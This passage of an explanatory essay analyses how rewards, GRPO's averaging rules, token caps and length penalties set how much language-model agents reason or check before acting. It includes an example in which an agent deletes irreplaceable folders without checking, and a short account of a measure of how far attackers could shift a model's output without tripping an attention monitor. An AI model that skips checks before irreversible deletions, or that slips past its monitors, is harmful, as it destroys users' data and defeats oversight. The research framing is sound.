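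Many hazards in agent work have this structure. The command nearly always runs on a test server, and the web page the agent reads almost never contains hidden instructions. In the folder example, an agent that never checks still gets 95% of the available reward if every success, common or rare, is given a reward of 1. Training can also fail to correct the agent, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of rollouts that all skip the check and fail.

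The agent spares more of the rare, irreplaceable folders when the reward for sparing them is larger. With κ still at 0.5 and the reward for deleting a disposable folder still at 1, the agent spares 70% of the irreplaceable folders if the reward for sparing one is 2. If that reward is 3, it spares 96% and wrongly keeps fewer than 1% of the disposable folders.

I think the model is too optimistic about rare hazards, though, because its penalty for gathering information shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. The penalty for removing all doubt is 0.35 when a folder is equally likely to be disposable or not, but only 0.10 when 95% of folders are disposable, even though listing a folder's contents takes the same number of tokens. For a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 cases, a reward of about 3.5 is enough to start some checking at κ = 0.5. If a conclusive check instead has a flat penalty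 of 0.05, the reward has to exceed 50.

Cheap, unreliable checks can make up some of the difference. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, analyzes an agent that can glance at K records but verify only B of them, when a fraction p of the records are informative. The share of verified records that turn out to be informative is at most about

p + c√(JK/B), with c no more than 0.59

where J is the mutual information between the glance and whether the record is informative. With p = 1%, a very weak screen (J = 0.001 bits) and 100 glances for every verification, that share could rise from 1% to at most about 20%. How close an agent gets depends on whether the screen occasionally gives a very strong indication. If its scores have thin tails, like a bell curve's, extra glances add little.

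### Choices that would refute the model

An observer who knows nothing about an agent's cost of information can still test the model, because it rules out certain patterns across many choices. A single choice is rarely enough, since almost any choice fits some cost of information. According to *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025), Caplin and Dean (2015) reduced the test to two conditions.

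The first condition is "no improving action switches". It holds if, across all the cases in which the agent took a given action, no other action would have paid more on average. With equal rewards, an agent fails if 60% of the folders it deletes are irreplaceable, since it would do better by keeping them. The cost of information can't explain this failure, however high it is, because the agent made poor use of what it had already learned.

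The second condition, "no improving attention cycles", compares decisions with different stakes. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time when a correct answer earns 1, and 70% of the time when it earns 10. Its expected rewards total 0.9 + 7 = 7.9. Swapping its two ways of gathering information would have raised the total to 0.7 + 9 = 9.7 at the same total information cost. If the two problems are otherwise alike, this refutes costly optimal learning for any cost function. An agent that is 90% accurate on the large reward and 70% accurate on the small one satisfies the condition.

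In laboratory experiments by Dean and Neligh, described in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), participants' choices were broadly consistent with optimal learning when the researchers assumed no particular form for the cost of information. The entropy-based cost fits behavior less well. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* lists several known violations, including that people respond less to incentives than this cost predicts.

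### Training losses as incentives to learn

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) ran this kind of test in *Modeling machine learning* on a neural network that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. They varied the loss function, the score that training is designed to lower, much as an experimenter varies what a participant can earn.

The network's behavior systematically departed from the first model the researchers tested, in which a network has a fixed set of things it could learn and picks whichever gives the lowest loss. A model of costly learning fit better, as if the network learned more when the loss made learning more worthwhile. *Modeling Machine Learning*, the working-paper version, calls the implied cost a "pseudo-cost" that may not match the computing resources the network uses.

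A follow-up, *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), found that a common engineering practice can backfire for this reason. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than raising a false alarm, so engineers often give pneumonia cases more weight in the loss. The researchers trained a network with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1. They also trained it without this weighting and adjusted its predictions afterwards to reflect the same priorities. Even when scored by the weighted loss, the network trained without the weighting did better at every stage of training and in all five runs. The result was the same when transformers classified ordinary images.

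Their explanation is that a loss function gives a model two incentives, one to choose well given what it knows and another to learn more. Heavy weights set the first incentive correctly but can weaken the second. With a standard logarithmic loss and 99-to-1 weights, a model should report about 96% if it thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, and about 98.5% if it thinks the chance is 40%. The two reports are almost the same, so the model gains little by finding out which estimate is right.

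The folder example shows the same danger if the two rewards still add up to 2 but the developer splits them 99 to 1. The agent then gets 1.98 for sparing an irreplaceable folder and 0.02 for deleting a disposable one. At κ = 0.5 it keeps every folder and again checks nothing. A larger reward for the rare case encourages checking only if the agent still loses a worthwhile reward when it raises a false alarm.

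Autor and colleagues recommend training without the weights and adjusting the predictions later. This is harder with an agent, because nobody can adjust a deletion afterward. A developer could have the agent report a probability and let a separate rule decide whether to delete. The experiments also study what a classifier learns during training, so they are only indirect evidence about how much a trained agent looks up during a task.

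### Language models as inattentive agents

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, apply the Caplin–Dean conditions to language models and conclude that a language-model agent behaves as a rationally inattentive utility maximizer. In their example, an agent built on the open model LLaMA sorts text into six levels of hate speech. They use 200 pairs, each consisting of a text's true level and the level the agent chose, to reconstruct the payoffs the agent seems to pursue. These payoffs are higher for correct labels than for wrong ones, and highest for correctly labeling the most toxic text.

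I don't find this very convincing, because the method has to infer both the payoffs and the costs of information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that the test then loses specificity. An agent that values every outcome equally and has no information costs satisfies both conditions trivially. Jain and Krishnamurthy exclude such solutions by looking for payoffs that pass by as wide a margin as possible, but the fit remains loose. With six states, six actions and two environments (the minimum for the test), they count 74 adjustable numbers to satisfy 62 inequalities. The 200 observations are also few for a table with 36 cells. The reconstructed payoffs may show little more than that the agent usually labeled the text correctly.

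Jain and Krishnamurthy also describe self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs the earlier tokens in its context, as a special type of rational inattention. Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, develop this comparison into a security tool. They ask how far an attacker could shift a model's output by slightly altering the numerical form of its input, without setting off a monitor that tracks how widely the model spreads its attention weights. They tried the measure on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M, both tiny by current standards, and it gave the two models different safety profiles.

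The mathematical link is limited. Attention weights follow the same exponential formula as the choice rule, with match scores between tokens in place of payoffs. But the attention formula has no counterpart to the weights P⁰, which a rationally inattentive agent sets for itself. Those weights let the agent in the folder example stop checking altogether, whereas an attention head gives at least some weight to every token it can attend to.

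The two meanings of "attention" also concern different stages of an agent's work. Transformer attention combines information already in the context, and standard attention takes the same amount of computation wherever the weights fall. In economics, attention means acquiring the information. If an agent never lists the folder's contents, its attention weights can't supply the missing information. The security measure may still be useful, but it isn't evidence that language models economize on information.

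A deeper objection is that no part of a language model is penalized for mutual information, although researchers can build a system that is. In *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) trained a simulated manager to set wages and subtracted from its reward a penalty proportional to the estimated mutual information between what it observed and what it did. With the penalty, the manager learned simpler and less profitable pay schemes. If developers penalize deliberation at all when they train language models to reason, they usually penalize the number of tokens. An agent then loses a lot of reward for reading a long file that tells it nothing new and very little for reading one line that overturns its plan, whereas an entropy-based penalty would be zero for the file and large for the line.

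## How rewards for correct answers and token caps set reasoning length

Developers can also reward only the final answer and not penalize tokens. The token penalty λ in the value-of-computation model is then zero, so another check is worth doing if it has any chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one.

Suppose half of a model's rollouts on some problem include a final check, and the check raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 55%. About 52% of the correct rollouts will contain the check, compared with 47% of the wrong ones. Training therefore makes checking more likely, even if the check makes the rollout ten times as long.

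### Length drift without a price

Responses often keep growing after the extra length has stopped helping. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) tracked a fixed set of questions that a model answered correctly on every sample at one point in training. Responses to these questions still got longer, even though accuracy could not improve. Algorithms like GRPO get no learning signal from such questions, so the tendency to write more probably spread from harder ones.

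*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion parameters. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model wrote responses nearly twice as long as with a limit of 16,000, but earned little extra reward. The paper calls this pattern "length inertia". Length also rose quickly, with no gain in reward, when the format rules let the model keep writing after its final answer. The developers stopped this by requiring the response to end there.

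Responses also grow longer outside mathematics. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), average responses on a benchmark of professional tasks grew from about 1,900 tokens for legal tasks and 2,400 for finance tasks to about 4,900 for both. These runs had no effective KL penalty, a term that keeps the trained model close to the one it started from. However, language models graded the responses and may have scored longer ones higher just for their length.

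Training can also shorten responses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO to reason about audio ended up writing almost nothing, because it could earn the reward with a terse answer. Adding a reward for reasoning quality without a length penalty made responses grow uncontrollably. An outcome reward lengthens reasoning only when writing more improves the score or the training algorithm favors length.

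### The length bias in GRPO

Standard GRPO averages the update over the tokens in each rollout before averaging across rollouts. If rollout i has advantage A_i and length |o_i|, each of its tokens gets a push proportional to

A_i / |o_i|

A failed rollout with an advantage of −1 gets a push of −0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.000125 if it is 8,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long failures less than short ones. Among correct rollouts, the bias favors short ones because they get a stronger push per token.

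Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that this bias accounts for some of the growth in length that others had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. They found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm on which GRPO builds, even though the PPO formula doesn't include it. They suspected that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every training example has the same length.

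Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the token cap, instead of by each rollout's own length. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with both algorithms. At first, responses grew longer as the reward rose under both. When the reward's growth slowed, responses kept getting longer under GRPO but leveled off under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test benchmarks. However, it makes the updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

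### A competing explanation

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, agree that training on failed rollouts lengthens responses and training on successful ones shortens them, but they dispute the reason. They point out that a longer rollout also adds more terms to the sum, so dividing by length doesn't necessarily make its loss smaller. They focus on the marker that ends a rollout. When a rollout fails, training makes every token in it less likely, including the end marker, so the model becomes more likely to continue past that point. Success makes the model more likely to stop there.

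The objection doesn't remove the length bias, though. Ignoring the limits on how far one update can go, the update from a rollout is

(A_i / |o_i|) · ∇ log π(o_i)

where ∇ log π(o_i) is the change in weights that would make the whole rollout more likely. The extra terms in a longer rollout are already part of this quantity, because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to that of the rollout. The factor in front still shrinks with length. In effect, GRPO treats the two failures above as if they had scored −0.001 and −0.000125. The end-marker effect can operate at the same time, and Dr. GRPO does nothing to stop it.

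Fatemi and colleagues also find that, with PPO's usual settings, the average loss on a rollout of T tokens is roughly proportional to −20R/T, where R is positive for a success and negative for a failure. If R is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000, so PPO can lower its loss by making failures longer.

To test this, they trained a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on four olympiad problems that it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5. The loss fell as the responses grew. Since the model never solved the problems, the growth can't be explained by longer responses turning wrong answers into correct ones. Under GRPO, however, responses to the same problems collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. Every rollout in the group was wrong, so all the advantages were zero and only the KL penalty remained.

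Trainers can therefore control response length by choosing how difficult the training problems are. On three sets of AIME problems that the model solved 16% to 37.5% of the time, responses became shorter as accuracy improved, under both PPO and GRPO. Fatemi and colleagues therefore propose a second training phase on problems that the model can solve at least sometimes. Using just eight problems, they cut the average response length of two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models by 54% and 40% across four benchmarks.

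Reported average accuracy rose slightly, but the whole gain came from a multiple-choice science benchmark. On the three mathematics benchmarks, each model lost between 1.2 and 3.2 percentage points. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for using half as many tokens.

Wrong responses can grow much longer when the reward doesn't penalize their length. In another training run, from *Residual Advantage* (2026), the reward penalized length only for correct responses. These stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while wrong ones rose to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the cap. Part of the gap reflects difficulty, since hard problems produce both longer attempts and more failures. The results also come from a single run.

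### What other averaging rules favor

A programmer can switch averaging rules by changing a line of code. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two runs that differ only in their averaging rule, one drifting toward concise answers and the other toward rambling. The main alternative to GRPO's rule is to average over all the tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight. Long failures then no longer receive a smaller penalty per token, but the balance between successes and failures changes.

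Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and 1,000 tokens long, and the other 12 are wrong and 8,000 tokens long. The advantages are about +1.73 for the correct rollouts and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Under standard GRPO, the two groups have equal total weight, because 4 × 1.73 ≈ 12 × 0.58. When the average runs over all tokens instead, the wrong rollouts get eight times the weight of the correct ones, so the update mostly makes the wrong rollouts less likely.

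In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose averaging over tokens separately for successful and failed rollouts, then combining the two averages, weighting each by its number of rollouts.

| Averaging rule | What it favors |
|---|---|
| Within each rollout, then across rollouts (standard GRPO) | Long failures over short ones, and short successes over long ones |
| Over all tokens in the group | Whichever of successes and failures are longer get more weight |
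| Sum over tokens, divided by a constant (Dr. GRPO) | No length bias in the expected update, but more noise |
| Separately for successes and failures (balanced aggregation) | Equal total weight for successes and failures, with longer rollouts counting more within each |

They compared balanced aggregation with averaging over all tokens and averaging within rollouts, using two Qwen models and two sets of math problems. Averaging over all tokens did better than averaging within rollouts on the model whose response lengths varied most, but worse on the model whose failures were much longer than its successes. Balanced aggregation was usually best or close to it by the end of training, though its lead was often under a percentage point. Averaging over all tokens was the least stable. In one setting, its accuracy fell from a peak of 48.4% to 43.5% at the last step, while accuracy with balanced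 aggregation fell from 48.8% to 46.4%.

Liu and colleagues use "bias" to mean a departure from the update that would raise the expected reward. Huang and colleagues use it to mean an imbalance between successes and failures, which the mathematically correct update can also have when failures are long. A developer may reasonably accept some bias of one kind to avoid the instability caused by the other.

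Removing a length bias can make responses longer. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, studied GSPO, a relative of GRPO that accepts or rejects updates for whole rollouts instead of single tokens. When they trained the same vision-language model on the same data with each algorithm, its responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. GSPO discards a larger share of the updates from failures than from successes, so the preference for short successes, which comes from dividing by length, dominates. After they canceled that division, responses grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens in one text model and from 6,757 to 11,014 in another, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 2.9 and 6.9 points, respectively.

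Dr. GRPO removed essentially the same division and made responses shorter. The two results are consistent if failures drove length in one case and successes in the other. The training data also mattered, since adding harder mathematics problems reversed the shrinkage under GSPO. How long an agent thinks can therefore depend on an averaging rule that nobody chose with deliberation in mind.

### How much of the length is wasted

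The truncation experiment by Guan and colleagues, in which 64.3% of thinking tokens came after measured accuracy first peaked, also gives the loss in accuracy from continuing. On average, the full traces ended 9.03 percentage points below their peaks. The two kinds of waste didn't go together:

| Benchmark | Tokens after the peak | Accuracy lost from peak to end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
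| AIME (harder mathematics) | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 61.4% | 17.0 points |

On MATH500, the extra thinking was mostly redundant but harmless. Noise in the measured peaks matters more for the large losses on the science questions. If a model would answer correctly half the time wherever the researchers cut a trace, and they sampled 16 answers at each of 32 cuts, the highest measured accuracy would be about 75% on average. The trace would then seem to lose 25 points from its peak even though its true accuracy never changed. Noise inflates the peak most when the model is unsure of its answer, and not at all when the model always gives the same one.

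The share of wasted tokens also varied by model, from 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for a Qwen3 model. Even when the same model attempted the same question twice, the share differed by about 20 percentage points on average. A fixed limit for each question would therefore cut some attempts too early and let others run too long. Three of the six models learned to reason largely by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers without penalizing length.

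In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish verbose overthinking, where a model keeps reasoning after reaching the correct answer but still gives that answer, from harmful overthinking, where it ends up with a wrong one. They forced models to answer after each step of their reasoning, mostly on questions with images. If each model had stopped when it first had the right answer, average accuracy would have been nearly 10% higher. Nobody could use this stopping rule without already knowing the answer, and it also gives credit for lucky guesses that the model later abandons.

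Lucky guesses, however, probably don't explain every case in which a model loses a correct answer. They should be more common on multiple-choice questions, but models lost a correct answer on only 11% of those, compared with 24% of the questions that required them to write their own answer. Existing early-stopping methods cut verbose overthinking by up to half without reducing harmful overthinking. Simply shortening traces may therefore save money without making answers more reliable.

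### What a token cap teaches

The reward doesn't limit length, so developers usually set a token cap, mainly to limit the expense of training on long rollouts. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cap can become part of how the model behaves, so its effect can last after training.

Researchers trained three small open models with GRPO on mathematics problems, using token caps well below the length the models normally needed. A rollout that reached the cap without a final answer got zero reward, the same as a wrong answer. The researchers then tested the models on 60 AIME problems with various token limits, some far above the training cap. They ran each combination of model and cap three times. The table gives the average difference in accuracy from the untrained base model at the same limit.

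| Model and training cap | At the cap | At the largest limit | Mean length at the largest limit, base → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4k | +34.8 points | −30.2 points (64k) | 27,320 → 4,970 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8k | +42.4 | −24.6 (64k) | 27,320 → 6,220 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 1k | +10.9 | −24.8 (16k) | 6,850 → 1,050 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 2k | +14.8 | −20.6 (16k) | 6,850 → 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 1k | +23.3 | −25.4 (16k) | 6,110 → 1,010 |
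| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 2k | +12.6 | −13.1 (16k) | 6,110 → 1,970 |

All 18 runs showed the same crossover. A developer who tested these models only at the training cap would see a large improvement and miss the damage at higher limits, so Zavidnyi and colleagues recommend testing at several limits. The trained models barely used the extra tokens that higher limits allowed. In one 8k run, the trained model's accuracy was 56.5% at limits of 16k, 32k and 64k, while the base model's rose from 34.2% to 78.8%.

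The result also holds when models train on puzzles instead of mathematics. After training on 104 types of procedurally generated puzzles, Qwen gained 31.1 points on AIME at its 4k-token cap but lost 25.0 at 64k. Gemma gained 21.7 points at its cap and lost 15.0 at the largest limit. Nemotron gained only 0.6 and lost 10.6, so a cap can do harm even when training brings almost no benefit.

Part of the accuracy gain from training under a token cap comes from the model learning to finish in time. The base Qwen model failed to finish any of its AIME attempts within 4,000 tokens. Cutting off its reasoning near that point and making it answer raised its accuracy by 8.9 points. That is about a quarter of the improvement from training, so the trained model must also have learned to do more within 4,000 tokens. On science questions, making the base model answer added 56.2 points, so much of what looks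 like better reasoning there may just be finishing on time.

### Why the cap persists

Suppose a model generates eight rollouts on a hard problem with a cap of 8,000 tokens. One finds a shortcut and finishes correctly. The other seven use sound reasoning that would have reached the right answer at 20,000 tokens, but they hit the cap. GRPO gives the short rollout an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Because sound but unfinished solutions get the same reward as wrong ones, training discourages the longer approach.

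When a rollout finishes with a wrong answer, training makes its end marker less likely, which pushes the model to write more. A rollout that hits the cap has no end marker, so the negative update falls entirely on tokens that continued the reasoning, which pushes the model to write less.

Zavidnyi and colleagues changed one part of the 8k Qwen training at a time to find what causes the effect:

| Training variant | Change from base at 8k | Change from base at 64k |
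|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | +41.3 points | −22.3 points |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Harder problems | +34.2 | −24.2 |
| Ignoring rollouts that hit the cap | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Extra penalty near the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Forcing an answer at the cap | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Dr. GRPO's length correction | +39.3 | −23.1 |
| Weak KL penalty | +37.9 | −22.5 |
| Stronger KL penalty | +23.2 | −8.6 |
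| Imitating naturally short solutions | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| Imitating artificially cut solutions | +9.3 | −38.4 |

Each row is one training run, and the accuracies behind most of them have 95% intervals of around ±10 points, so only large differences between rows mean much. Removing GRPO's length bias changed almost nothing, so that bias isn't the cause. How often rollouts hit the cap matters a lot. Before training, Qwen failed to finish 24% of its responses to the easier problems within 8,000 tokens, compared with 79% for the standard set.

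Ignoring the capped rollouts removes the penalty on them, but the model is still rewarded only for solutions that fit under the cap. Forcing an answer lets a long rollout earn the reward. This nearly eliminated the loss at 64k, but it also eliminated the gain at 8k, presumably because the model no longer had to finish under the cap. The stronger KL penalty prevented more than half the loss but also removed nearly half the gain.

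The imitation experiments are the most revealing. Both used the base model's own correct solutions, with reasoning of at most about 4,000 tokens. In one set, the model had finished naturally. For the other, the researchers cut longer traces off at 4,096 tokens, prompted for an answer and kept the cases where it was right. Only the cut traces harmed accuracy at larger token limits, so short examples alone don't teach a model to stop early. The damage came from examples that ended the reasoning before the model would have, and it occurred without reinforcement learning.

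The effect of a token cap persisted after the cap was raised, even when the prompt had stated the cap during training. In separate runs, the prompt gave a budget of either 4,000 or 16,000 tokens. When tested without that sentence and with room for 64,000 tokens, the 4k model scored 52.2% and the 16k model 65.0%, against 76.1% for the base model. A larger cap seems to do less damage, but each model trained with only one budget, so training did little to teach it that the stated number could change.

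### Withheld effort or changed ability

If the capped model loses accuracy only because it stops too soon, making it continue should restore that accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues tried this with the 4k Qwen model. They deleted its final answer and end-of-thinking marker, added the word "Wait", and let it continue, repeating this up to four times. With a 64k limit, accuracy didn't change on AIME, but it rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. They conclude that training compressed the model's reasoning and didn't just teach it to stop early.

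This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model reasons as before but stops sooner. It is weaker evidence that the model has lost the ability to solve the harder problems. The four interventions added only about 2,600 tokens on AIME, while the trained model's traces were about 22,000 tokens shorter than the base model's. The model was also continuing a trace it had already built around a short solution, and "Wait" may prompt it to recheck that solution without leading it to a different method.

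A better test would give the trained model the first 10,000 tokens of a successful base-model trace and see whether it could finish. Success would suggest that the model still has the ability but no longer starts such traces on its own. Retraining the model briefly with a larger cap would also help. If accuracy returned after a few updates, the ability was probably still in the weights.

Training rewarded solutions that fit within the token cap, so the model learned to produce them. It need not have held back because it anticipated some consequence, and Zavidnyi and colleagues note that their measurements can't show whether the model represents the cap at all. Still, the model deliberates too little whenever the user would have paid for the longer solution, and raising the output limit doesn't fix this.

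How far this applies to leading models is unknown. The three models have only four to five billion active parameters, the caps were deliberately tight, and the tests used single questions instead of agent tasks with tools. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's much larger caps would have cut off far fewer rollouts on comparable problems. But the same pressure could appear at any scale if developers train on tasks that often need more tokens than the cap allows.

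### When a cap saves money

The same effect can be useful where long reasoning adds little. With a 64k limit, the Qwen model trained with an 8k cap scored 2.2 points below its base on GPQA-Diamond, but its average response fell from 11,150 tokens to 4,560. On LiveCodeBench, it lost 1.0 point and used 78% fewer tokens, a trade many customers would accept for the smaller bill. With the tighter 4k training cap, it lost about 9 points on each benchmark. Nemotron did slightly better than its base on GPQA-Diamond after mathematics training with either cap.

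Li, Lou and colleagues found a similar split in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), when they compared standard GRPO with a version that penalizes correct answers longer than 4,000 tokens. On MATH500, average length fell from 5,788 tokens to 1,438, and the score fell only from 87.2 to 86.5. On AIME 2024, length fell from 12,885 tokens to 3,419, but the score dropped from 41.0 to 32.5.

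## Length penalties: designs, trade-offs and side effects

A length penalty subtracts a small amount from the score for each token, whereas a token cap affects a rollout only when it reaches the cap. The developer can set the size of the penalty and vary it by problem, which in the value-of-computation model means choosing λ.

### Charging for tokens in correct answers

The simplest design charges a flat price γ for every token, but only when the answer is correct. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write it as

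R = 1 − γL if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

where L is the length in tokens. With γ = 0.00005, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0.90. A correct answer longer than 20,000 tokens scores below zero, which is worse than a wrong answer, so γ has to be small if long solutions are to remain worthwhile.

Charging only for successes makes a big difference on hard problems. In the earlier worked example, the agent paid for its tokens whether or not it succeeded, and it didn't attempt the hardest problem. If it pays only when it succeeds, it maximizes p(t)(1 − γt), so a long shot costs it little. With the same illustrative numbers and a price of 0.0001 per token, the best lengths and the resulting accuracies are:

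| τ | Price on every rollout | Price on correct rollouts only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,445 tokens, 85% | 1,448 tokens, 85% |
| 2,000 | 3,008 tokens, 70% | 3,007 tokens, 70% |
| 8,000 | 942 tokens, 10% | 4,302 tokens, 37% |
| 10,000 | 0 tokens, 0% | 4,429 tokens, 32% |

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, also charge only correct answers, but they compare each one with the other correct answers to the same problem:

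R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z)), with z = (L − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the correct rollouts only. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps z to a value between 0 and 1, so as long as α is below 1, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

Suppose four correct answers have lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. With α = 0.2 they score about 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.83, and answers ten times as long would get the same scores. Near the average length, each extra token lowers the score by about α/(4 × std), where std is the standard deviation of the lengths. That is about 0.00002 here and a tenth of that for the longer set. Problems with long solutions that vary widely in length therefore get a lower λ. λ also rises as training makes the solutions more similar in length, because the standard deviation shrinks.

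Arora and Zanette trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on 3,200 mathematics problems for only 100 steps. With a penalty strength of α = 0.1, the larger model's responses on MATH500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, with a 1% drop in accuracy. With α = 0.2, responses on AIME 2024 fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, with a 2% drop in accuracy. Compared with the same training without a penalty, α = 0.2 cut token use by 77% on the grade-school problems in GSM8K but by only 22% on AIME. The strongest penalty, α = 0.4, hurt performance noticeably more, probably because length fell too fast for the model to adapt.

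They also prove that, in an idealized setting, the penalty does not reduce accuracy. The proof assumes that the model can set its response to each prompt independently. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to be brief on easy problems can also change how it responds to hard ones.

### Budgets and pass rates

Another approach is to let the model think without penalty up to some length. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a soft penalty that starts at one threshold and grows until a hard cutoff. Laser, described in *ExpThink* (2026), uses a step in the reward at a target length. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), some penalties grow more slowly for long responses to leave room for the reasoning that difficult questions need.

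A single budget treats all problems alike, so several designs use the pass rate, the share of a problem's rollouts that are correct, as a measure of difficulty. Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), which Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, introduced, scores each rollout as

R = correct − β·L·max(p, 1/K)

where "correct" is 1 or 0, p is the pass rate and K is the number of rollouts. With 16 rollouts, a token costs 16 times as much on a problem that the model always solves as on one that it solves once or never. Wrong rollouts pay too.

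*When to Continue Thinking* (2025) uses a switch instead, with no penalty until the group's accuracy reaches a threshold. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), the report on a small agent model from the company Boss Zhipin, combines a budget with the pass rate:

R = task reward − α·p·(L − b)/(L_max − b)

The fraction can't go below 0 or above 1. The budget b is the median length of correct answers to that problem from earlier versions of the model. Training alternates between phases with and without this penalty so that the model keeps exploring longer solutions.

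The pass rate is only a rough guide to the value of more thinking. A problem that the model never solves gets the lowest penalty whether it needs another 5,000 tokens or is hopeless. A high pass rate doesn't prove that checking is wasted, either. In the folder example, an agent that deletes without looking succeeds on every disposable folder, so the penalty for looking is highest on those folders, even though the agent can't tell them from the irreplaceable ones until it has looked.

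Xiang and colleagues tested ALP on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model that already reasoned at length. Token use fell by about half without a significant loss of accuracy. The trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, compared with 2.41 times for the original. They interpret this as the model moving saved tokens to hard problems, but the ratio could also have risen because easy answers got shorter. The test stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, which limited how many tokens either model could use on a hard problem. It also classified problems as hard based on each model's own failures, so long failed attempts raise the ratio.

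### Paying for improvement

De Sabbata and colleagues turned the value of computation itself into a training reward. For a question x with the correct answer y, a reasoning trace z of l(z) tokens scores

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ·l(z)

The first two terms measure how much the trace raises the log-probability of the correct answer. The penalty per token, γ, is constant, but the benefit of extra tokens varies. If 100 extra tokens raise the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 90%, the gain is 2.2, and the tokens are worth writing when γ is below 0.022. If they raise it from 90% to 99%, the gain is 0.095, and γ has to be below 0.00095.

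This reward measures the value of computation because it subtracts log π(y | x), the model's starting point. Subtracting that term doesn't affect which traces the training selects, because De Sabbata and colleagues sampled four traces per question and kept those that scored above the question's average, and the starting point is the same for all four. The practical difference from a flat length penalty is that the reward depends on how strongly a trace supports the correct answer, while an outcome reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

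A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 146 tokens with this method and 215 with STaR, an older method that trains on traces leading to correct answers. Accuracy was 63.5% against 61.9% for STaR, a difference within the margin of error. These traces are very short by current standards, and the models had no earlier training in long reasoning.

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, apply a similar idea to models that choose among listed options:

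R = S(p₁) − S(p₀) − λ·max(0, L − B)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities assigned to the options before and after reasoning, and S scores them against the right answer. Each token beyond the budget B incurs a penalty of λ = 0.0001. An almost empty trace scores zero, so reasoning that makes the decision worse than the first guess scores lower than not reasoning.

The designs impose quite different prices:

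| Design | Price of one more token | Where the model pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat price | γ | Correct answers to every problem |
| Arora and Zanette | About α/(4 × std) near the average length | Correct answers, with a lower price where their lengths vary widely |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Zero up to B, then λ | Every long trace |
| Xiang and colleagues | β × pass rate, but at least β/K | All rollouts, most on easy problems |
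| *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* | Zero up to b, then α × pass rate/(L_max − b) | Long rollouts, except on problems with no correct rollout |
| De Sabbata and colleagues | γ | Every trace |

### How a correct answer can lose

These are the penalties in the reward. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in its group, which can greatly change the penalties' effect.

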